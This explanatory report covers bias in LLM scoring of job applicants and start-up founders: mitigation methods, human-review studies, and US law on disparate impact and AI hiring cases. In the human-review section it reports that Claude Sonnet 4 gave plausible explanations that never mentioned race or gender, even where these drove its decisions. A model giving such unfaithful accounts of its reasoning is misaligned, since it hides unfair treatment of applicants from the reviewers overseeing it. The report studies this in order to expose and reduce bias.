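Instructions sometimes reduce bias. Bowen, Price and colleagues found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2025) that telling models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the racial gap in loan approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. Another version of the paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), reports that the models had originally treated Black applicants worse than otherwise identical White applicants. A mortgage application is a short list of mostly financial facts, so it may be closer to Karvonen and Marks's simple test than to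 a full résumé with a company description.

Another option is to reword the job advert, but this can replace one gap with another. When Kitahara and Yamaguchi used inclusive wording instead of phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", White candidates averaged 7.16 out of 10, while Black, Asian and Hispanic candidates averaged between 8.26 and 8.45. The gap could be much smaller in practice, because the models tested were small and were told each candidate's race outright.

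An instruction can also discourage a model from correcting for discrimination. *Generative AI and Price Discrimination in the Housing Market*, by Tanlamai, Khern-am-nuai and Cohen, compares human asking prices with GPT-4o's estimates for 284,749 American homes. Homes in mostly White neighbourhoods cost more than similar homes in minority neighbourhoods, but the gap was smaller in GPT-4o's estimates. McGill University's *New AAAI research examines AI's impact on people, platforms and markets* reports a reduction of 8.7%. Estimates in the study's appendix suggest that this figure is a percentage of the home's price, and that it amounts to more than a third of the gap.

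In one test, Tanlamai and colleagues had GPT-4o price houses and told it not to "correct for or remove any discriminatory effects". If this instruction widens the gap, it suggests that GPT-4o normally corrects for some discrimination. It wouldn't show that asking for fairness backfires, because the prompt asked for the opposite. The evidence is also indirect for hiring, which involves judging people rather than houses. Still, employers should be wary of prompts that tell a model to disregard the topic of discrimination, since the model could then stop correcting for it.

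### Fixed criteria, shuffled order and repeated scoring

With fixed criteria, the model rates each requirement separately and ordinary code combines the ratings. This prevents the model from changing the weights from one applicant to the next, and lets an auditor see which criterion produced a gap in scores. But the criteria themselves can still be unfair. If one of them is "attended a top-50 university", the system will consistently favor graduates of elite universities.

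Evidence that this structure improves scores is modest. DealsFlow, the start-up screening system from Tang and colleagues, uses it. On the 142 older investments, the full system had a 71% chance of ranking a surviving company above a write-off, compared with 68% when the model scored freely, but neither figure measures bias. Most of the improvement came from the second call, in which the model looks for reasons to lower the ratings.

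Scoring people separately also stops the other applicants from affecting the result. Valkanova (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested models for the attraction effect, a well-known human bias. If an employer is torn between Ana, who has more experience, and Ben, who has better technical skills, adding a third candidate who is slightly worse than Ana in both respects tends to make Ana look better.

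If a firm needs side-by-side comparisons, it should show the model the candidates in different orders and allow ties, because many models favour whoever is listed first. With two candidates, the firm should run both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. Ten candidates can be listed in over 3.6 million orders, but ten runs are enough to put each candidate in every position once.

Averaging repeated scores of the same profile reduces random variation, which matters most near a cut-off. But it can also make a consistent bias more likely to determine who ranks higher. Suppose Daniel and Danielle are equally qualified, a model scores Danielle 2 points lower on average, and each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one score each, Danielle ranks higher about 39% of the time. With the average of 25 scores each, she ranks higher only 8% of the time. Averaging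 also helps stronger candidates beat weaker ones, so it is worth doing, but only after a paired-profile test has shown that the remaining bias is small.

### Editing the model's internal representation

When a language model processes text, each layer turns every word into a long list of numbers called activations. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to race or gender. Karvonen and Marks found these patterns using invented scenarios, then changed them while the model was processing real résumés.

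For race, they averaged the activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, a particular combination of the numbers that changes with race. They adjusted it for how much each number normally varies. Whenever the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

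v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here, v is the original list of activations, v′ the edited one, and u the direction, scaled to a length of 1. The product v · u measures how far the activations lie along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages on this measure. If texts about Black people average 3 and texts about White people average 7, the edit sets every résumé to 5 and leaves everything unrelated to that direction unchanged. Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender at every word and in every layer. They chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero had badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

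The edit reduced the gaps from as much as 11 points, with the Meta description, to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 in all. It also worked when the only clue to race was the college, even though the invented scenarios hadn't used colleges. This suggests that the models had been responding to race in that test and not just to the colleges' reputations.

The table shows two possible side effects. The interview rates are for the realistic prompts, and the test scores are from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

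| Model | Interview rate before edit | After | MMLU score before edit | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to removing bias, but this can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. If the rates of two equally large groups differ by 12 points, raising the lower rate to match the higher one adds only 6 points to the overall rate. The overall rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient. MMLU doesn't measure whether a model can tell good applicants from bad ones, so a deployer would need to test that separately.

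The study compares only Black and White applicants and men and women, not applicants of different ages or with disabilities. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so a firm can't use it on commercial models that it can reach only through the provider's servers. The provider could make the edit itself, but its customers would have to trust that it had done so.

### Adjusting results by group

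A deployer can also leave the model alone and equalise selection rates by adjusting its results, for example by using a different cut-off for each group or reserving places on the shortlist. If one group's scores are 0.2 standard deviations lower, lowering that group's cut-off by the same amount closes the gap in selection rates. In hiring, the law may forbid this, as the next section explains.

Equal selection rates don't show that lowering a group's cut-off was right. If the model had underrated the group by 0.2 standard deviations, the lower cut-off corrects the error. If the group's applicants had less relevant experience, the lower cut-off favours them over better-qualified people. A paired-profile test can help distinguish the two cases.

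The adjustment also covers only the groups someone thought to include. In the test by Anzenberg and colleagues, GPT-4o treated men and women almost equally but racial groups unequally. The adjustment also doesn't fix decisions that flip unpredictably when the name changes, because those flips can cancel out within each group.

A balanced shortlist doesn't guarantee a balanced outcome if people make the final choice. *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019) varied the share of men and women on shortlists to isolate the bias of the people choosing from them. According to Kaya and Bogers, research has found that gender-balanced shortlists reduce bias in some occupations but not in those where the people choosing have strong preferences.

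### Does human review catch the bias?

Many employers rely on a person to correct the AI. Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested whether this works in an experiment with 528 Americans recruited online, described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Participants chose candidates for 16 jobs, including systems analyst, nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each round, they saw five résumés and picked three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth was an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose.

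Each participant did four rounds, the first without AI advice and the others with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice. The researchers wrote the recommendations to control the amount of bias. With no advice or neutral advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often. With moderately biased advice, they favoured whichever group the AI favoured. With severely biased advice, they followed it about 90% of the time.

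These results may overstate the problem in practice. Participants had to choose between equally good candidates, so following the advice never meant picking a weaker one, and a professional recruiter might take more care. The moderate level of bias was also based on the embedding models from Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 study, and most current chat models show much smaller gaps. But a smaller bias is harder to notice. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious preferences, but that is too small an effect to rely on.

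Reading the model's explanations does little to reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision depended on the applicant's apparent race or gender. None of its explanations mentioned race or gender. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, citing 20 years of experience and transferable skills, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing an outdated format and too much government work. Each explanation sounds reasonable, so a reviewer who sees only one has no reason to object.

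Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025 at Jobindex, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a matching model suggested 100 people from a database of over 180,000 CVs, with names and photos hidden. Recruiters could check the list or skip it and search for themselves. The table shows each process's selection rate for women divided by its rate for men.

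| How candidates were selected | Vacancies | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI's top suggestions, with no human choice | 58,765 | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 21,695 | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the AI's list | 37,070 | 0.85 |
| – their choices from the list | 37,070 | 0.79 |
| – their choices from searches afterwards | 37,070 | 0.88 |

The AI alone was therefore less balanced than the recruiters, and recruiters who used it were the most balanced. The first finding is more reliable. For the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, the AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 and the recruiters' final choices 0.85, so differences between vacancies can't explain the improvement.

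The finding that AI helps recruiters is weaker, because recruiters chose when to use the list. They may have skipped it more often for jobs in male-dominated fields. The ratios also compare the people selected with everyone in the database, including those unsuited to the job. But the mix of jobs can't fully explain the overall gap, since men were overrepresented among the people contacted in 85% of job categories, including childcare.

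The Jobindex model is a specialised matching program, and it may have learned from choices recruiters made when they could still see names and photos. A current chat model could do better or worse. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes a large study of hiring algorithms in actual use that also found worrying patterns in whom they reject. Neither study supports the claim that AI screening is fairer than human screening.

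### In what order should a deployer apply them?

The order matters because some remedies can hide a problem that an earlier step would have fixed. A reasonable sequence would be:

1. Write down the criteria and check that each one is relevant to the job. This comes first because no later step can rescue a bad criterion.

2. Run a paired-profile test on the whole system, using the real prompt, company description and cut-off. Include borderline candidates, proxies such as colleges and hobbies, and a few people who clearly lack a required qualification. If the answers differ within 5% of pairs, it takes about 1,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap.

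3. Remove names, pronouns and other fields that the criteria don't need, before any model reads the profile. Then repeat the test with the proxies still in place.

4. Score people one at a time against the criteria, and average several runs. If the system has to rank people, rotate their order and allow ties.

5. If a gap remains, try a fairness instruction, a different model or, with an open-weight model, an internal edit. Change one thing at a time and keep only what works in the test. Check that the system still recognises good candidates and that individual decisions haven't become less stable. Consider adjusting results by group only after taking legal advice.

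6. Have reviewers make their own choices before they see the AI's. Wilson's participants showed little bias until they received biased advice. Reviewers should also read a random sample of profiles from below the cut-off, since otherwise they will never see the people the system wrongly rejected. (Choosing by lottery among nearly equal candidates is another option, discussed in the section on ethics.)

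7. Repeat the test whenever the model, prompt or job description changes. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the racial gap changed direction between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, so a correction designed for the older model would have made the newer one worse. Even an update that keeps the same underlying model can matter, because post-training may change the size of these effects, as the comparison in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* suggests. As GPT-4.1's results changed within a year under the same identifier, a deployer should also repeat the test every few months when no change has been announced.

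## What does United States law allow?

American employers may use AI to score applicants. No federal statute deals specifically with the practice, but ordinary discrimination law applies. It forbids employers to treat people differently because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability, and it restricts neutral criteria that exclude one group without good reason. The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the restriction on neutral criteria, but rejected applicants can still sue. Investors have much more freedom, because most of these laws cover only employment.

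### What each side has to prove

Three federal statutes matter most in hiring. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 or over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act protects disabled people. Title VII and the disability statute apply to employers with at least 15 employees, and the age statute to those with at least 20.

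In a disparate-treatment case, the applicant has to prove that the employer discriminated intentionally. Few employers admit this, so courts often proceed in stages. The applicant first shows that she was qualified and that the circumstances of her rejection suggest discrimination. The employer then gives a legitimate reason, and she tries to prove that the reason is a pretext. Under Title VII, she only has to prove that her sex or race was one motivating factor, but in an age claim she has to prove that she would not have been rejected but for her age.

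A paired-profile test suits this kind of case. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described testing for causation by changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. If a model accepts a résumé from Daniel and rejects the same one from Danielle, that is good evidence that sex caused the rejection. Whether it proves intent is less clear, since the company may not have wanted that result. An employer that saw the result and kept using the model would find it harder to deny intent.

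Men and White applicants can sue for discrimination on the same terms as anyone else. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), which ended a stricter test that some courts had applied to majority groups. The ruling matters for AI scoring because most of the gaps auditors find in current models favour women and Black applicants.

A disparate-impact claim requires no proof of intent. The Supreme Court interpreted Title VII to allow such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress wrote the disparate-impact rule into the statute in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out the rule's three steps in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact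 Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that challenges its usual reading.

Suppose a firm's AI system rejects everyone with a career break of more than a year. A rejected woman must first identify that practice and show that it causes a disparity, for example that 95% of men pass but only 85% of women. The firm must then prove that the rule is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", perhaps with evidence that people who have had long breaks do worse in this job. If the firm succeeds, she can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative that would exclude fewer women, such as a short skills test.

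The first step is awkward with a language model because the model doesn't apply a list of separate rules. Under Title VII, though, a court can treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated. The third step may be easier than usual because an expert can rerun the same applicants with a different prompt or with some fields removed and count who gets through.

An employer can't excuse an unfair cut-off by showing that its final selections were balanced. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employer used a written test that disproportionately excluded Black candidates, then promoted enough of those who passed to even out the overall results. The Supreme Court held that the Black candidates who failed could still sue. An employer whose AI system disproportionately rejects women therefore can't rely on interviewers to correct the imbalance later.

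The rules differ somewhat between the three statutes:

| Statute | What a disparate-impact claimant shows | What the employer must prove in defence |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | A particular practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | A particular practice causes a disparity against older people | The practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age |
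| Americans with Disabilities Act | A criterion screens out, or tends to screen out, a disabled person | The criterion is job related and consistent with business necessity, and reasonable accommodation wouldn't solve the problem |

The age defence is easier for employers to meet, because a factor can be reasonable without being necessary. The disability rule is stricter in one respect, because a claimant may not need statistics about a group. This is appropriate because disabilities vary so much that a group average would be of little use.

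### What is left of the four-fifths rule?

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies used it to decide when to treat a disparity as evidence of disparate impact. The rule has never been part of the statute, and an employer that meets it can still lose in court.

In the example of the career break, women's pass rate is 0.89 times men's, which is above the rule's threshold of 0.8. But if 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, the gap is more than seven standard errors, and courts often treat two or three as significant. The rule can also mislead when the sample is small. If an employer picks four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.75, which is below 0.8, but picking one more woman would have erased the gap.

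The Guidelines also explain how an employer can validate a test, which means showing that it predicts job performance. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these statutes, now plans to withdraw the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official timetable was a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and other agencies could keep using the Guidelines. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December. The federal government's personnel office has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31, as NT Lakis reports in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

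Withdrawal would leave employers without an official benchmark, but it would not change the statute. An employer could still calculate impact ratios, and a claimant could still present them as evidence in court alongside a significance test.

### The federal government against disparate impact

The withdrawal is part of a wider policy. President Trump's Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC then decided to stop investigating disparate-impact complaints, arguing that intentional discrimination is more serious. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain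 biases.

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional. It argued that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer who fears liability will choose people by race to even out the results. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done best. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the people who passed.

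The opinion would make all three steps harder for applicants. An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself, not some outside factor, caused the disparity. They would also have to prove that their alternative works equally well, and they would lose if there were reasonable disagreement about its cost or effectiveness.

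Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion mischaracterises how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute's text and purpose, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Their argument about the text is strong. Congress chose the word "necessity", which is hard to read as "convenient", and it amended the law in 1991 partly to put the burden of proof back on employers after the Supreme Court had moved it to applicants. The opinion is more persuasive on causation, because the Supreme Court demanded "robust causality" in a 2015 housing case. Courts could accept the opinion's argument about causation and reject the rest.

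The dispute affects how the law treats the elite-education premium. The opinion treats aptitude tests and SAT scores as presumptively job related, and its reasoning would probably also cover a degree from a famous university. Under the traditional reading, if a claimant showed that the premium excluded many more Black applicants, the employer would have to prove that such degrees matter for the job. Duke Power failed to prove this for its diploma requirement, and few employers have the data to do so.

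Federal agencies have to follow the opinion, but the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) points out that it is not a court ruling. Courts can ignore it, and private claims can proceed. The opinion also expressly does not address age discrimination. Because of the EEOC's withdrawal, an applicant who suspects a biased score now has to pay for the investigation or find a lawyer willing to do so. Former EEOC leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers too, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that relaxed its checks because of the opinion could still lose a private lawsuit.

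### Can an employer correct the scores?

One remedy from the previous section, using a lower cut-off for one racial group, is almost certainly illegal in hiring. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to "adjust the scores of, use different cutoffs for, or otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to state employment offices' practice of reporting scores on a government aptitude test as percentiles within each racial group.

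Courts have not settled whether an AI profile score is an employment-related "test". An employer would gain little by arguing that it isn't, because giving one race a lower cut-off is also disparate treatment. The ban on adjusting scores by group applies even when a paired-profile test shows that the model underrates a group by the amount of the adjustment, so the employer has to fix or replace the model instead.

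Remedies that treat every applicant alike are legally much safer. Deleting names, rotating the order of candidates and scoring each person separately don't give anyone a different cut-off. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court also accepted that an employer may consider how to design a test so that everyone has a fair opportunity, as long as it does so before using the test. New Haven lost that case because it threw out test results over their racial pattern.

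The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, arguing that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Under that view, an employer that tries several models and keeps the one with the most even selection rates could be at legal risk. An employer that switches because the old model gave different answers to identical résumés is in a stronger position, since it is removing unequal treatment and not aiming for a particular balance. An employer should therefore record the reason for each change, and preferably test models before scoring any real applicant.

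### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case about AI screening concerns Workday, which sells HR software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued the company in federal court in California in February 2023. Mobley is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He alleges that Workday's tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him, as Hale reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026).

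Workday didn't offer any of those jobs, so the first dispute was whether Mobley could sue it. The federal statutes count an employer's agents as employers. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin accepted that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a task they would normally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but she allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed.

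The deciding factor under this theory is how much judgement the employer delegates. A filter that rejects everyone without a nursing licence applies the employer's rule, while a model that ranks nurses by how promising they look makes part of the decision. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises employers, makes the same distinction in a review of the year's AI employment law and warns that the employer may be liable as well as the vendor.

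It is unclear whether the developer of a general chatbot could be liable as an employer's agent. If a recruiter pastes sixty LinkedIn pages into ChatGPT, the model ranks the candidates, but OpenAI has no contract to screen that employer's applicants and may not know that the recruiter is using ChatGPT this way. The argument for treating OpenAI as an agent therefore seems weaker than in Workday's case. The recruiter's employer remains liable either way.

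In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. Workday then argued that the age statute's disparate-impact rule protects only existing employees. Two federal appeals courts, covering the regions around Chicago and Atlanta, have read the statute that way in other cases. Lin rejected the argument on March 6, 2026, so a higher court may have to resolve the conflict. If Workday's reading prevailed, much of the case would fail, because the collective action is about age.

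On May 28, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that some bias tests Workday had prepared at its lawyers' direction could stay confidential, but that the underlying data on how the tools performed could not. A company can therefore withhold some of its own audits from applicants who sue, but their expert may be able to run a new audit on the same data.

On June 22, Lin rejected most of Workday's attempt to dismiss the latest version of the complaint. Her main ruling allowed the claim under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to go ahead, even though many of the applicants live elsewhere and applied for jobs in other states. She held that it was enough for them to allege that Workday designs and runs the screening tools from its California headquarters. Workday also argued that it couldn't be liable under California law if its customers weren't. Lawyers at Duane Morris explain in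 *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that she rejected this too, because an agent in California can be directly liable for its own discrimination. If the ruling stands, it could expose many other AI vendors based in California to claims from across the country.

Lin also let a disability claim proceed. One applicant, who has asthma and survived cancer, alleges that the tools can infer illness from proxies such as employment gaps. But Duane Morris notes that Workday challenged only the late addition of this theory, not its substance. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that penalising a career gap is disability discrimination.

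Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly, and struck allegations about Workday's own hiring. In a statement quoted by Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company called the claims false. It said that its tools don't make hiring decisions and use only qualifications, not race, age or disability. Leaving out those traits would answer a claim of disparate treatment, but a tool that doesn't use age can still have a disparate impact on older applicants if it uses graduation years.

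The two sides were still gathering evidence around the start of September. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold on January 20, 2026, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which doesn't require them to prove bias. The 1970 statute is best known for regulating credit bureaus, but it also covers background checks on job applicants.

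In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold collects information applicants never supplied, including social media profiles, location data and records of their internet activity. They quote Eightfold marketing that lists LinkedIn, Crunchbase and GitHub among the company's public sources. They also allege that Eightfold's model gives each applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5 for their "likelihood of success", and that employers often look only at applicants with scores near the top. Both women say they were qualified but employers rejected them without an interview.

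The statute applies if Eightfold is a "consumer reporting agency" that supplies "consumer reports" for employment purposes. An agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. A consumer report is a communication that bears on someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, among other things, and is used to help decide whether they get a job. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is such an agency and its scores are such reports, because it builds the scores from several sources and sells them to employers. The law firm Fox Rothschild thinks the argument gets stronger as a tool moves from organising facts, such as job titles, to inferring qualities, such as whether someone fits a company's culture.

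If the plaintiffs are right, an employer would have to tell applicants about the report in a separate document and get their written permission. Before rejecting someone because of it, the employer would have to send them a copy and a summary of their rights. Applicants could then dispute mistakes. They would also learn that a system had scored them and what information it had used, but these requirements would not make a biased model fairer.

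Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argued that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency, and that the statute doesn't cover software that analyses information people supplied themselves. Eightfold has said publicly that its platform uses only data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided.

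Eightfold says it draws on more than a billion profiles, but the complaint leaves unclear whether it looks up each applicant in outside sources or only used those profiles to train its model. Looking up each applicant would be much more like preparing a traditional background report. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that collecting people's data to train a scoring algorithm could be enough to make a company a reporting agency. The Trump administration withdrew that advice in 2025, so the court will have to interpret the statute without it.

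The case is now in federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion on August 4. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green reviewed the case about a month later, and no decision seems to have been reported since. The claims about how Eightfold collects and uses data therefore remain allegations.

The damages could be large. According to Fox Rothschild, damages under the federal statute range from $100 to $1,000 per violation. The plaintiffs also rely on a broader California law, which lets an individual claim at least $10,000 but excludes class actions from this minimum.

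A ruling for the plaintiffs would mostly affect vendors, because an employer that scores résumés with its own system isn't supplying a report to anyone else. It would be a particular problem for vendors that score people who never applied, since they would need permission from strangers.

### State and city rules

Some states and New York City have gone further than Congress by regulating automated hiring tools directly. The table shows the main rules for profile scoring.

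| Place | In force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Enforced since July 2023 | Independent bias audit, published summary, notice to candidates |
| California, discrimination rules | October 1, 2025 | State discrimination law covers automated systems, and evidence of bias testing, or its absence, can count |
| Illinois | January 1, 2026 | No discriminatory use of AI, and notice to applicants |
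| Texas | January 1, 2026 | No use of AI with intent to discriminate |
| California, privacy rules | January 1, 2027 | Disclosure, and an opt-out or a documented exception, where technology replaces a human decision |
| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | Notice and disclosure |
| Connecticut | October 1, 2027 | Written notice that names the tool and the kinds of data it uses |

New York City's Local Law 144 is the only one of these that requires a bias audit. An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, no more than a year before the employer uses the tool. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can fail the four-fifths rule and still be legal to use under this law. It also doesn't require testing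 for age or disability bias.

The audit can also make a tool look fairer than it is in practice. When a tool gives scores, the city's rules count everyone above the median as passing. Because impact ratios tend to worsen as selection gets stricter, an employer that interviews only the top few per cent could publish a much better ratio than its own cut-off produces.

The law also leaves out many systems, because it applies only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

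Colorado's first AI law went further. It would have required employers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to assess the risks of their systems every year. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that the law violated free speech and other constitutional rights, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On April 27, a federal judge suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general. The judge did not rule on whether the law was constitutional.

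Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It drops the risk-management programmes and annual assessments, and focuses on telling people when an automated system affects an important decision. The state published draft rules in August and took comments until October 26. The lawsuit is paused, but xAI has 28 days after the final rules come out to ask the court to block the new law.

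Illinois requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, but hasn't settled what the notice must contain. The state proposed detailed rules on May 15, 2026, then withdrew them on June 2, but employers must still give notice. The law also bars employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group.

California's legislature passed another bill, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto it. It covers firing and discipline, so it would make little difference to who gets an interview.

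Congress has made little progress toward pre-empting, or overriding, state laws in this area. President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws in December 2025, and the White House sent Congress a list of proposals in March 2026. The most detailed bill so far is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. For three years, it would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but states could still regulate how employers use them. The law firm Epstein Becker Green therefore expects existing hiring rules to remain in force even if Congress passes the draft as written.

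### Why funding is different

A VC firm that buys shares in a start-up doesn't employ the founder, so Title VII and the other employment statutes don't apply. The rules on automated hiring mostly don't either. The credit-reporting theory in *Kistler* would also be hard to extend to founders, because it depends on the score being used for employment. The law that does apply varies with the kind of money:

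| Decision | Main federal law | Traits covered |
|---|---|---|
| Buying shares in a start-up | Section 1981 | Race, including ancestry |
| Lending to a business | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and some others |
| Grant from an organisation that receives federal money | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Race, colour, national origin |
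| Grant directly from a government agency | The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection | Race and sex most strictly, others weakly |
| Grant from a foundation's own money | Section 1981, if the grant is a contract | Race, including ancestry |

Section 1981, part of an 1866 law to protect people freed from slavery, gives everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race. It applies to private companies of any size but covers only intentional discrimination, so an investor whose neutral criteria exclude most Black founders doesn't violate it.

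The founder also has to show that race decided the outcome. The Supreme Court set this standard in 2020 in a case brought by a Black entrepreneur whose television channels Comcast had refused to carry. A founder rejected by an AI system would have difficulty meeting it. Even if a paired-profile test showed that the firm's model gave Black founders lower scores, the founder would still have to show that he would have got the money under a White name, which is hard when the firm turns down nearly everyone. He would also have to show that the firm intended the difference, and that it wasn't just the result of an unpredictable model.

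An investor that uses race openly faces much more legal risk. Fearless Fund, a VC firm in Atlanta, ran a contest that awarded $20,000 grants to businesses majority-owned by Black women. The American Alliance for Equal Rights, a group that campaigns against racial preferences, sued in 2023. In June 2024, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the contest probably violated Section 1981 and ordered Fearless Fund to suspend it while the case continued. The firm had argued that its grants were charitable gifts protected as free expression. The court treated the contest as a contract because entrants gave the firm something in return, such as permission to use their ideas and images for publicity. The two sides settled that September, and the contest closed.

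The ruling was preliminary, and it binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Still, an investor or foundation that tells a model to add points for founders of a particular race would take a similar risk. Telling it to favour founders from elite universities carries no such risk under Section 1981, even though current models show much larger gaps by university than by race.

Section 1981 doesn't cover sex, and no general federal statute seems to ban sex discrimination in buying shares. Using a model that systematically led investors to offer women less money, or more, could therefore be legal under federal law. State law may fill part of this gap. California forbids businesses to discriminate by sex in the services they provide, though how far this applies to investments is uncertain. A 2023 California law also requires many VC firms to report the combined demographics of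 the founders they fund. These reports could reveal a disparity but wouldn't show whether a scoring model caused it.

Loan applicants have better protection. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers both business and personal credit, and bans discrimination by sex and age as well as race. A lender that rejects an application must give specific reasons, at least if the applicant asks. An applicant told only that the model gave her a low score wouldn't know which facts counted against her. Many start-ups raise their first money through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares, and it isn't clear how far the Act applies to these.

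Whether disparate impact applies to lending is also disputed. Federal regulators long assumed that it did, but in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules. Under the proposal, lenders would still be responsible for intentional discrimination, including using a proxy in order to exclude a group.

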